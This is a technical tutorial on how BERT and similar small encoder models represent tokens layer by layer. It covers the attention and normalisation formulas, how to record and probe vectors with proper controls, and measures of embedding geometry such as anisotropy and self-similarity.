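# Mapping embedding spaces and tracking token representations layer by layer in BERT and other small encoder models

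## How BERT represents a token, and what there is to map

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns a text into vectors, or lists of numbers, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. Other programs use these vectors for tasks such as searching documents or finding people's names in news stories. In BERT-base, the common version, each vector has 768 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, called an embedding space.

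BERT computes its vectors in stages, called layers, and each layer updates all of them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose a network and two training tasks, and training determined the positions of the vectors. Researchers therefore have to measure how the vectors are arranged and what information a token's vector gains from layer to layer.

BERT is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. In an encoder, every token (a word or word piece that the model handles as one unit) can draw on the tokens before and after it. In GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

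### From a sentence to layer 0

*A study on the embedding spaces of the BERT language model* (Luisto, 2024) uses the sentence "Then the bear waited for the door to open with a serendipitous smile." to show how the case-sensitive version of BERT-base handles text. The tokenizer first splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary of about 29,000. Common words have their own entries, but "serendipitous" is split into five pieces (se, ##ren, ##di, ##pit and ##ous, where ## marks a piece that continues a word), so no single vector in the model stands for it. The sentence becomes 18 tokens, including the full stop. BERT then adds the special markers [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end, which brings the input to 20 tokens.

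Each vocabulary entry has an index that identifies one row in a table of learned vectors. That row is the token's input embedding. The table contains about 22 million of the model's 108 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Context has no effect at this stage, so both occurrences of "the" in the sentence (index 1103) get the same row, as do "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb.

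To the input embedding BERT adds a position embedding, one of 512 learned vectors for the places in the sequence, and a segment embedding, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two texts. It then normalises the sum:

$$x_i^{0} = \mathrm{LN}(e_i + p_i + s_i)$$

Here $e_i$, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the input, position and segment embeddings of token $i$, and $x_i^{0}$ is its vector at layer 0. Luisto found that most input embeddings have lengths between 1.0 and 1.75, while the position embeddings have lengths just under 0.5 and the two segment embeddings have lengths of 0.70 and 0.72. The segment embedding is the same for every token of a single text, so the tokens' vectors at layer 0 differ mainly by word and less by position.

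LN stands for layer normalisation. It takes one vector $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then stretches and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The four numbers (1, 2, 3, 6) have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), before the stretch and shift. The length of this result is 2, the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the original length was. With 768 coordinates it would be about 27.7.

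### One block, step by step

The 20 vectors now pass through twelve blocks with the same structure and different learned weights. A block has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters the block and $n$ for the number of tokens. Attention runs in twelve parallel copies called heads, and head $h$ computes

$$q_i^h = x_iW_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_j^h = x_jW_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_j^h = x_jW_V^h + b_V^h$$

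$$a_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h\cdot k_j^h/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i^h\cdot k_m^h/\sqrt{64}\right)}$$

The block then combines the heads and applies the feed-forward network:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h W_O^h + b_O$$

$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i)$$

$$x_i' = \mathrm{LN}(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(u) = \mathrm{GELU}(uW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

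The symbols are these:

- $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors, of 64 numbers each. The matrices $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ (768 by 64) produce them.
- $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight of token $j$ for token $i$ in head $h$. The formula, called a softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1 over all $j$. The dot in $q\cdot k$ is the dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add.
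- $W_O^h$ (64 by 768) brings a head's result back to full width.
- $u_i$ is the vector after attention, and $x_i'$ the vector that leaves the block.
- $W_1$ (768 by 3072) and $W_2$ (3072 by 768) are the weights of the feed-forward network. GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero.
- Every $b$ is a learned vector that the model adds.

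Vaswani and colleagues wrote attention differently, with the heads' outputs laid end to end before one large matrix. The form above follows Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, who split that matrix by head. The numbers come out the same, and it becomes plain what attention does. It sends every token's vector through a linear map, $W_V^hW_O^h$, and adds up the results with the attention weights. (Their own sum stops at token $i$, because they describe GPT-style models. In BERT it runs over the whole text.)

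Consider a toy case with one head and two-number vectors. The head is updating "bear", and its weights for "the", "bear" and "waited" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The transformed vectors of those tokens are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −1), so the weighted sum is (0.8, 0.7). This sum is added to the vector "bear" came in with. If that was (3, 1), the vector that goes on to the normalisation is (3.8, 1.7), which still contains most of the old one. The residual connection is the path that adds a sublayer's output to its input.

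Information passes between tokens only through attention. The feed-forward network holds about two thirds of a block's 7.1 million parameters, but it processes each token separately. Neither sublayer takes word order into account. If BERT had no position embeddings, the two copies of "the" would enter with identical vectors, get identical attention weights and sums, and still be identical after all twelve blocks.

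### The training tasks, and why they shape the last layers

The masked-word head sits on top of the last block and turns a final-layer vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues describe it only as a softmax over the vocabulary. In Google's released code, the vector goes through one more 768-by-768 layer with a GELU and a normalisation. The head then takes the dot product of the result with each input embedding, adds a learned number for each entry, and applies the softmax.

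The main training task uses this head. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random. They replaced 80% of those with a marker, [MASK], and 10% with a random token, and left the last 10% unchanged. In all three cases the model had to recover the original token from the final vector at that position. They used this mixture because [MASK] never occurs in ordinary use, so a model trained on it alone would be badly prepared for ordinary text. And because any normal-looking token might be a target, the training rewards a context-dependent vector for every token.

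The other task is next-sentence prediction. Each training input joined two passages. Half the time the second had followed the first in the source, and half the time it was a random passage. A classifier used the final [CLS] vector to predict which, and reached 97–98% accuracy. This was the only pre-training task that used the [CLS] vector directly. People use the vector to represent sentences even without further training, though Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation in that case.

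Training error is computed only from the final vectors of the chosen tokens and of [CLS]. For a chosen token, it measures whether the head can predict the right word from the layer-12 vector, not whether that vector describes the word well in general. One would therefore expect the last layer to specialise in prediction, and general information about a token to be somewhat easier to extract from slightly lower layers.

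Devlin and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to tag names of people, places and organisations, using vectors from an unchanged BERT-base as input. They scored the tagger with F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its tags that are correct.

| Vectors used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, before the first block | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
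| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Last four layers, laid end to end | 96.1 |
| (Whole model retrained on the task) | 96.4 |

The last layer is 0.7 below its neighbour. This is weak evidence, since the gap is small and comes from a single task, averaged over five runs with no spread given, but it is in the direction the training would suggest. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, also cites a more specific account by Voita and colleagues (2019), in which masked-word training leads the earlier layers to gain context while losing information about the token's own identity, which the later layers then rebuild.

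The masking recipe affects the vectors. When Devlin and colleagues replaced every chosen token with [MASK], the score for name tagging from unchanged vectors fell from 94.9 to 94.0, while accuracy on a sentence-pair task with the whole model retrained barely changed, from 84.2 to 84.3. Retraining can hide such differences, but a map of the unchanged vectors includes them in full.

Text length matters too, because the position embeddings beyond the first 128 were trained far less than the others. Training used sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and 512 for the rest.

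### Thirteen sets of vectors

For a text of $n$ tokens, BERT-base produces 13 sets of $n$ vectors, one at layer 0 and one from each of its twelve blocks. Each vector contains 768 numbers. The bear sentence produces 260 vectors, or 199,680 numbers. This count leaves out the queries, keys, values and halfway vectors $u_i$ that each block also computes. The labels early for layers 1–4, middle for 5–8 and late for 9–12 are only a convention.

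The vectors in all 13 sets have the same width, but for most purposes each set is a separate space with its own geometry. Each block has its own weights, fitted to the vectors that arrive at that depth, so a value of 0.8 in coordinate 500 can affect block 3 and block 10 quite differently. A classifier that works at layer 3 may not work at layer 10, and a distance of 5 may be large at one layer and small at another.

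They are still related because of the residual connection. Without it, each layer's output would simply replace the previous vector. One could then shuffle the 768 coordinates at layer 3, rearrange the weights on either side to match, and get exactly the same outputs, so coordinate 500 at layer 3 would have no reason to correspond to coordinate 500 at layer 4. With a residual connection, the block adds its result to the old vector coordinate by coordinate, so the same shuffle would have to be applied at every layer to keep the outputs unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues gave all sublayers the same output width to make this addition possible. It therefore makes sense to ask how far a token moved between layers 3 and 4, or whether something of its input embedding is left at layer 9. The architecture does not determine how much is left, because a block can also add the negative of what is there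 and cancel it.

In BERT the addition is not quite clean, because normalisation comes after it. Each of the 24 sublayers adds its output and then recentres, rescales and stretches the whole vector, old part included. Later designs mostly normalise before the sublayer:

$$u_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x_i' = u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i))$$

Here each sublayer works on a normalised copy, and the running vector itself changes only by addition. The vector after the last block is therefore the layer-0 vector plus the sum of all the sublayer outputs, a view that Ferrando and colleagues call the residual stream. This additive structure makes layers easier to compare, but nothing resets the vector's length between blocks, so it can grow with depth and make comparison harder.

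### Cosine, distance and the linear classifier

Nearly everything one does with these vectors comes down to a few simple operations. Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, $\lVert a-b\rVert$.

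Take $a$ = (3, 4), $b$ = (6, 8) and $c$ = (4, 3). The cosine of $a$ and $b$ is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, since $b$ is $a$ doubled, and their distance is 5. The cosine of $a$ and $c$ is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and their distance is 1.41. So the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $b$ by cosine but $c$ by distance. The two measures can rank neighbours differently only when the vectors differ in length. A cosine of 0.96 also means little without a baseline, because in BERT even unrelated tokens tend to point in a similar direction (anisotropy).

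A linear classifier uses a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ to compute $w\cdot x + b$ for each vector $x$. It assigns $x$ to one class if the result is positive and to another if it is negative. Suppose two nouns lie at (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two verbs at (1, 3) and (0, 2). With $w$ = (1, −1) and $b$ = 0, the nouns score 1 and 2 and the verbs both score −2, so the line where the two coordinates are equal separates them. A new word at (2, 1.5) scores 0.5 and is classified as a noun. In 768 dimensions, the calculation is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line. With more than two classes, each class has its own $w$ and $b$, and a softmax is applied to the scores.

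Luisto tried this on BERT's input embeddings, with equal numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The linear classifier and two more flexible ones all got 83–86% right on words they had not trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. The linear classifier gave "bear" a 66% probability of being a verb and 18% of being a noun. Splitting the probability is reasonable, because the input embedding for "bear" is the same in every sentence and so can't show which meaning the writer intended. This test doesn't show whether later layers resolve the ambiguity.

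### Why small encoders

BERT-base is small by present standards, though Devlin and colleagues counted it among the larger models of 2018. Its weights take up about 416 megabytes, and an ordinary laptop can run it. Google published the weights under an open licence, so anyone can inspect or change every vector. Researchers can also check new measurements against many earlier studies of the same weights, which is hard to do with a newly released model. However, a finding about BERT may be a quirk of one training run, so it helps to repeat the measurement on related models.

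| Model | Released | Blocks | Numbers per vector | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | October 2018 | 12 | 768 | 110 million |
| RoBERTa-base | 2019 | 12 | 768 | 125 million |
| DistilBERT | 2019 | 6 | 768 | 66 million |
| BERT miniatures (24 models) | March 2020 | 2 to 12 | 128 to 768 | from 4 million |
| ModernBERT-base | December 2024 | 22 | 768 | 149 million |

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. It drops next-sentence prediction, but comparing the two models can only hint at how that task affected BERT's vectors, because the data and batch sizes changed as well. DistilBERT is a six-block model trained to imitate BERT's outputs. The miniatures vary depth and width separately, which helps show whether an effect occurs in layer 12 because it is the last layer or because it is the twelfth. They are also small enough to retrain easily, whereas Rogers and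 colleagues complained in 2020 that the size of models like BERT limited experiments that require retraining.

ModernBERT differs most from BERT. It normalises before each sublayer and has no position embeddings at layer 0. Instead it uses rotary positions, which rotate each query and key inside attention by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Both copies of "the" in the bear sentence therefore have identical vectors at layer 0 and differ only once they enter the blocks. Some blocks attend to the whole text and others only to a window of 128 tokens. A result that holds in both BERT and ModernBERT is unlikely to come from how BERT handles position or normalisation.

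### Where the vectors lie, what one can read from them, what the model uses

People ask three different questions about these vectors and often answer one with evidence for another. The first is where the vectors lie, how far apart and in which directions, and how this geometry changes from layer to layer. The second is what information one can read from them, for instance with a linear classifier, called a probe when used this way. The third is which of that information the model uses when it predicts a word.

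A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose every vector has two coordinates. The first ranges from −100 to 100 and is unrelated to grammar. The second is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Distances between these points depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so nouns and verbs look thoroughly mixed in a plot or a list of nearest neighbours. A classifier with $w$ = (0, 1) still labels every word correctly. But if all the later weights that multiply the second coordinate are zero, the model doesn't use it.

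Something similar may hold for syntax in BERT. Rogers and colleagues report that Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's token vectors with a learned linear map. They also report that in tests by Ettinger (2019), BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or its training task does not require much of it, and Rogers and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They also quote a warning from Tenney and colleagues that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". To find that out, one has to intervene by changing a vector in the middle of a forward pass and checking whether the prediction changes.

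## Recording the representations: models, texts and controls

To record BERT's vectors, a researcher chooses a trained model and a set of texts, runs the model on them with its weights frozen (unchanged), saves every token's vector at every layer, and keeps a table that links each vector to its token and sentence. If the saved files are complete, the researcher can decide later whether to average or discard any vectors. Changing the model or the texts requires running everything again.

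### The model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and several checkpoints are called BERT-base. The uncased one converts text to lower case, so "Turkey" and "turkey" get the same input embedding, while the cased one keeps them distinct. Many public checkpoints are fine-tuned, meaning the whole model was trained further on one task. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), which covers 247 tasks, reports that fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of its probes. A result from a fine-tuned checkpoint may therefore not hold for the original.

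### The texts

One option is to write pairs of texts that differ in a single word. Luisto compared "The mouse was gone. The cat sat useless." with the same text with "computer" in place of "cat". The word "mouse" has the same layer-0 vector in both, so any later difference must come from the changed word. But a handful of odd sentences like these can't show how BERT handles ordinary prose.

Natural text is more representative, but topic, length and vocabulary all vary at once. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that keeps the word fixed and takes its contexts from Wikipedia, for example "current" in articles on physics, economics and physical geography. They choose the article categories before extracting any vectors, so nobody can pick the categories that happen to separate best.

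The category is only a stand-in for the word's meaning. Vectors for "current" might separate just because the articles cover different topics. One check is to also record a word that means the same in all the articles, such as "large". If its vectors separate just as well, the separation for "current" is probably due to topic.

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used 1,200 examples per class, about 1% of the standard test collection it drew on, because the full collection is far larger than a statistical comparison needs. The examples should come from many sentences, because tokens from the same sentence share a context. For instance, 1,200 tokens from 50 sentences are weaker evidence than 1,200 tokens from 1,200 sentences.

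### Running the model and storing the vectors

Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, must be off, or the same sentence will give different vectors each time. Sentences that go through the model together need padding to equal length, and a mask must stop real tokens from attending to the padding. As a quick test, a sentence run alone and then in a batch should give the same vectors, apart from rounding.

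For 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens each, special markers included, BERT-base produces

$$1000 \times 25 \times 13 \times 768 \times 4 = 998{,}400{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1 GB, at 4 bytes a number. Two-byte numbers halve this and keep about three significant digits. Saving only one average per sentence would take 40 MB, but the individual tokens would be gone for good.

Computing time rarely limits this work. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared layers in 25 models, including BERT and ModernBERT, on 13 datasets. Extracting the vectors took 14.2 hours on one graphics card, and training probes on them took 50.1 hours.

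The accompanying table has one row per token, in the same order as the saved vectors. These are four of the 20 rows for the bear sentence:

| Row | Sentence | Position | Token | Characters | Word | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | [CLS] | none | none | none |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | bear | 9–13 | bear | noun |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | se | 49–51 | serendipitous | adjective |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | ##ous | 59–62 | serendipitous | adjective |

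The character column gives each token's start and end in the original text, which most tokenizers can output. Marques and colleagues recommend using these positions to find words instead of searching for matching strings, because some tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text than in the middle. The positions also distinguish the two copies of "the".

The table should also state how the layers are numbered. One appendix by Batra and colleagues includes the embedding layer among those extracted, while another describes only non-embedding layers, so a reader comparing their layer 1 with someone else's can't tell which vectors it contains.

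### One vector for a word or a sentence

BERT splits "serendipitous" into five pieces, but a part-of-speech label applies to the whole word. To get one vector per word, one can use the first piece, the last piece or the average. Devlin and colleagues used the first piece for name tagging, but at layer 0 the vector for "se" does little to identify the word. The last piece, "##ous", is a common adjective ending, so using it would make part of speech look easier to read at layer 0. The average uses all the pieces, but it tends to be shorter than a single piece's vector. For example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, while the originals have length 2. Distances would then differ between split and unsplit words for reasons unrelated to meaning. Whichever option one picks, the main result is worth repeating on unsplit words only.

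Researchers usually represent a whole sentence by either the [CLS] vector or the average of its token vectors, and this choice can change which layer looks best. Batra and colleagues found that probes on averaged tokens did best in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs, while probes on [CLS] did best in the last third in 66.8%.

Those two figures cover different tasks. The averaged runs were all single-text classification (such as sentiment or news topic), while the [CLS] runs also included sentence pairs and multiple-choice questions. The tables allow a fairer comparison between classification runs. Only 27 [CLS] runs of any kind peaked early, so at most 27 of the 107 [CLS] classification runs (25%) did. Among averaged classification runs on ordinary masked-word models, 53.6% peaked early. This difference is smaller than the one between the original figures, but still large.

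At layer 0 the [CLS] vector is identical for every text, so a probe cannot use it to tell texts apart. [CLS] gains information about the text only through attention, whereas the average of the token vectors already reflects which words the text contains. In matched classification runs, the average also scored higher than [CLS] in 96.3% of cases, by a mean of 8.3 points, so it is the better default for this kind of task.

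Including the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] in an average makes it depend on text length, because they make up 10% of a 20-token input but 40% of a 5-token one. It is safest to save them, because later analyses of attention need them, but leave them out when averaging.

### Which vector inside the block

The standard choice is to record each block's output, but a block also computes intermediate vectors. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes to test whether any of these work better. They recorded eight vectors per token in every block: the outputs of the two normalisations, of attention, of the two residual additions, and of the three steps of the feed-forward network (first linear map, activation function, second linear map). They averaged each vector over all tokens except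 special tokens and compared the probes' accuracy with that obtained from the last block's output.

The experiments covered 15 vision models, tested on 18 image datasets, and nine GPT-style language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, tested on 24 text classification tasks. None of the models was a text encoder.

| | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that was most often best | Activation in the feed-forward network (64.8% of model–dataset pairs) | Second normalisation (8 of 9 models) |
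| Where it was best | Most often the last block | Roughly 50–70% of the way up |
| Largest gain over the last block's output | Up to about 10 points | 4.1 points |
| Fixed rule they propose | Activation, last block | Second normalisation, 60% of the way up |
| Share of the best possible gain that the rule recovers | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Share recovered by the best layer using block outputs only | 31.9% | 39.3% |

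In the language models, the fixed rule scored an average of 2.44 points higher than the last block's output. The best possible gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best layer and vector using test scores.

Two features of the design make it risky to apply these rules to BERT. The activation vector is usually wider than the block's output (3,072 numbers against 768 in a model of BERT-base's size), so a probe on it has more weights to fit. In the language models, the advantage of the second normalisation may also come partly from scale. These models normalise before each sublayer, so a few tokens can have very long vectors and dominate an average. The second normalisation brings every token to a similar length before averaging. Odonnat and colleagues standardised the features for the vision probes, but they describe no such step for the language probes.

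BERT's block outputs are already normalised, so using another vector may help less. The nearest counterpart of the best-performing vector is $u_i$, the normalised vector that enters BERT's feed-forward network. ModernBERT normalises before each sublayer, so the eight definitions apply to it directly. Saving all eight for the 1,000 sentences would take about 12.9 GB in BERT-base. The block outputs are enough for a general map, and adding $u_i$ takes little extra storage.

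BERT's vectors can be saved before or after normalisation, depending on the research question. The next block receives the normalised vector. The sum before normalisation shows exactly what a sublayer added, which can't be recovered afterwards because normalisation discards length. Either way, the vectors should be saved raw. A few outlier dimensions can dominate distances, but correcting for them is a separate step that one may want to undo.

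### Controls to record at the same time

Layer 0 shows how much a probe can read without context. If a probe labels tokens as well from layer 0 as from layer 8, the label doesn't depend on the surrounding words. This comparison works only if the probe sees one token at a time. Devlin and colleagues' recurrent tagger read whole sentences, so it used some context even when it was scored on the embeddings.

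Probing the same architecture with random weights shows how much of a probe's performance comes from the architecture and from training the probe. An untrained BERT still gives different words different vectors and mixes tokens through attention, so a probe can do well above chance on it. With the usual starting weights, its attention scores (before the softmax) are typically only a few tenths in size, so it attends to all tokens almost equally. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* found that probes did significantly worse on a randomly initialised model than on the trained one. The number to report is the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and random models, averaged over several random initialisations.

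Shuffling the words in a sentence tests whether a result needs sentence structure or only the set of words. One shuffles whole words, keeping each word's pieces together and [CLS] and [SEP] in place, then runs the model again. If accuracy stays the same, word order wasn't necessary. A drop is harder to interpret, because BERT wasn't trained on shuffled text and may handle it badly in general. Training a new probe on vectors from the shuffled text at least removes the mismatch between the probe's training and test data.

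Comparing models trained with different seeds shows whether a result comes from BERT's training recipe or from one particular run. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the texts. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 uncased BERT-base models that differ only in these choices. For five of the models, it also released 28 checkpoints each, saved during training, which can be used to find when a pattern appears. All 165 checkpoints, including the finished models, take up about 68 GB, so the 25 finished models alone need about 10 GB.

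The original BERT was trained somewhat differently from the 25 models in the set. Sellam and colleagues trained theirs for two million steps on sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original was trained mostly on sequences of 128. On most benchmark tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at finding answers in a passage.

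Seeds seem to matter most in the upper half of the model. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2023) compared BERTs trained with different seeds and found a distance of around 0.02 between them in layers 1–6, rising to over 0.06 in layers 7–12. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of GPT-style models, found that token representations stayed similar across seeds. The two results are compatible, since *PolyPythias* measured what information probes could extract, and two models can hold the same information in different arrangements. Coordinate 500 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 500 in another, so one should compare each model's results rather than average vectors across seeds.

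Suppose layer 8 outscores layer 12 by an average of 0.72 points over five seeds, with differences of 1.2, 0.8, −0.3, 1.0 and 0.9. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in that mean. It draws five seeds at random with replacement, draws test examples in the same way, and recomputes the mean. After a thousand or so rounds, the middle 95% of the means gives a range of uncertainty. With a single model, one can resample only the test examples, so the range leaves out the variation between training runs.

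A probe also needs control tasks with arbitrary labels, but these use the vectors already saved.

### How a false layer pattern arises

Suppose a probe predicts a text's topic from single tokens, and the 25,000 tokens are split at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Almost every test token then comes from a sentence that also has tokens in the training set. This hardly matters at layer 0, where tokens from the same sentence have little in common. By layer 8, attention has mixed information between them, so they share traces of that sentence, and the probe can learn to recognise the sentence and repeat its label. Accuracy then rises with depth even if the probe has learned nothing about topics that would help with a new text. Splitting by sentence, or by document if neighbouring sentences are similar, avoids this problem.

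Vocabulary overlap between the probe's training and test data tends to inflate its accuracy at the early layers. If "door" is a noun in both sets, a probe at layer 0 can memorise the word's vector and its label. Testing only on words absent from the probe's training data prevents this.

Rare words are split into pieces more often than common ones, so word frequency can produce a misleading rise in probe accuracy across layers. Suppose a probe gets 90% of unsplit words right at every layer. For split words, represented by their first piece, it gets 40% right at layer 0 and 90% at layer 4, once attention has brought in the other pieces. If a fifth of the words are split, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. This could look like grammar emerging in the early layers, when BERT has only recombined the pieces of words. A probe can also predict the label from frequency if one class contains mostly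 common words and the other mostly rare ones. Matching the classes for frequency and reporting unsplit words separately deals with both problems.

In short English sentences, a probe can often tell subjects from objects by position alone, because the subject usually comes first. In BERT, this probe would do well at layer 0 and might get worse in later layers if position became harder to read. In ModernBERT, which has no position information at layer 0, accuracy would start lower and rise. The same shortcut would therefore suggest opposite accounts of where the two models process grammar. To control for this, one can vary the position by placing other sentences in front, or train a baseline probe on only position and word frequency. Only accuracy above that baseline needs a grammatical explanation.

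## Measuring the geometry of a layer before drawing it

A drawing reduces 768 dimensions to two, and a few simple measurements show in advance what it is likely to distort. The useful measurements are vector lengths, the average cosine similarity between random tokens, the share of the variance in each coordinate and each principal direction, and the intrinsic dimension. All of them run on a saved sample of a few thousand tokens, one layer at a time.

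### Lengths, angles and the average vector

Input embeddings are the easiest place to start, because they are the same in every sentence. Luisto found that their mean length in the cased BERT-base is 1.25. The position embeddings are much shorter, except for the one at position 0, which is about 1.5 long and almost identical to the input embedding of [CLS] (cosine 0.96). This makes [CLS] an outlier from the start, so it is best left out of the sample.

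The most similar pair of input embeddings in Luisto's list is "£1" and "£2", with a cosine of 0.93, followed by "northward" and "southward", with 0.91. "Northward" and "southward" have opposite meanings but occur in the same kinds of sentence. The least similar pairs are "and" with "Nope" and "and" with "smirked", both at −0.32. Cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions average 0 and have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so both extremes are far outside what chance would produce.

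Luisto also averaged all the input embeddings and found that a token's cosine with this average vector is 0.35 on average. That gives a quick lower limit for the average cosine between two tokens. Scale every embedding $e_i$ to length 1, call the result $u_i$, and let $\bar u$ be the average of the $u_i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2\ge 0.35^2\approx 0.12$$

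The inequality holds because $\bar u$ is at least as long as its projection onto any direction, and its projection onto the average vector is 0.35. So the input embeddings lean slightly in a common direction before BERT has processed any context. The same identity gives a layer's average cosine with much less computation, since one can average the unit vectors and square the length of the result instead of comparing every pair.

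### Anisotropy and Ethayarajh's three measures

Vectors are isotropic if they point equally in all directions. Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to share a direction, and Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences $x$ and $y$ in layer $\ell$:

$$A_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(x^\ell,y^\ell)\right]$$

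The average cosine between random words is also the baseline for judging other cosines. If a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but the vectors of random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than those of unrelated words.

Ethayarajh used three measures of how strongly context changes the vectors. In the formulas, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are either the vectors of one word in $n$ contexts or the vectors of the $n$ words in one sentence.

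$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}_\ell(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar x,x_i),\qquad \bar x=\frac1n\sum_i x_i$$

$$\mathrm{MEV}_\ell(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

- Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts. A value of 1 means that context changes nothing.
- Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between the words of a sentence and their mean.
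- Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is the share of a word's variation that lies along one direction. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the word's vectors, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. If MEV is 1, a single fixed vector can replace all the word's contextual vectors, apart from their lengths.

Ethayarajh subtracted $A_\ell$ from the first two measures and the MEV of a random set of words from the third. He took his sentences from a collection for judging sentence similarity and included only words that appeared in at least five of them.

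In cased BERT-base, anisotropy generally rose with depth, though it was much higher in layer 11 than in layer 12. Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth, so the upper layers give a word more context-specific vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the least self-similar, although they have few meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary more because of the variety of its contexts than because of its number of senses. Words in the same sentence became less similar in the upper layers, but their similarity stayed above the random baseline. MEV was below 5% in every layer.

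The baseline for intra-sentence similarity is too low, however, because each word is part of the mean it is compared with. For $n$ vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine $c$, the measure equals $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)c)/n}$. Ten unrelated words in a layer where random pairs have a cosine of 0.4 would get 0.68, or 0.28 after subtracting the baseline. Ethayarajh's average for BERT was mostly above 0.20, so it doesn't prove that words in a sentence are more alike than random words. A fairer baseline applies the same formula to groups of $n$ tokens from unrelated sentences.

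The 5% figure for MEV is also puzzling. For vectors of equal length, MEV can't be lower than their average cosine (two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 give 0.8), and BERT's normalisation keeps lengths fairly even. But a word's vectors in BERT have cosines much higher than 0.05. Ethayarajh may have subtracted each word's mean vector first, as standard principal component analysis does. The low value would then mean that the variation around the mean has no dominant direction, and the mean itself could still be a good substitute for the word. This is plausible because, in Ethayarajh's test of fixed vectors, one vector per word from BERT's layer 1 had a correlation of 0.315 with human similarity ratings on the SimLex-999 word list, compared with 0.194 for GloVe static embeddings.

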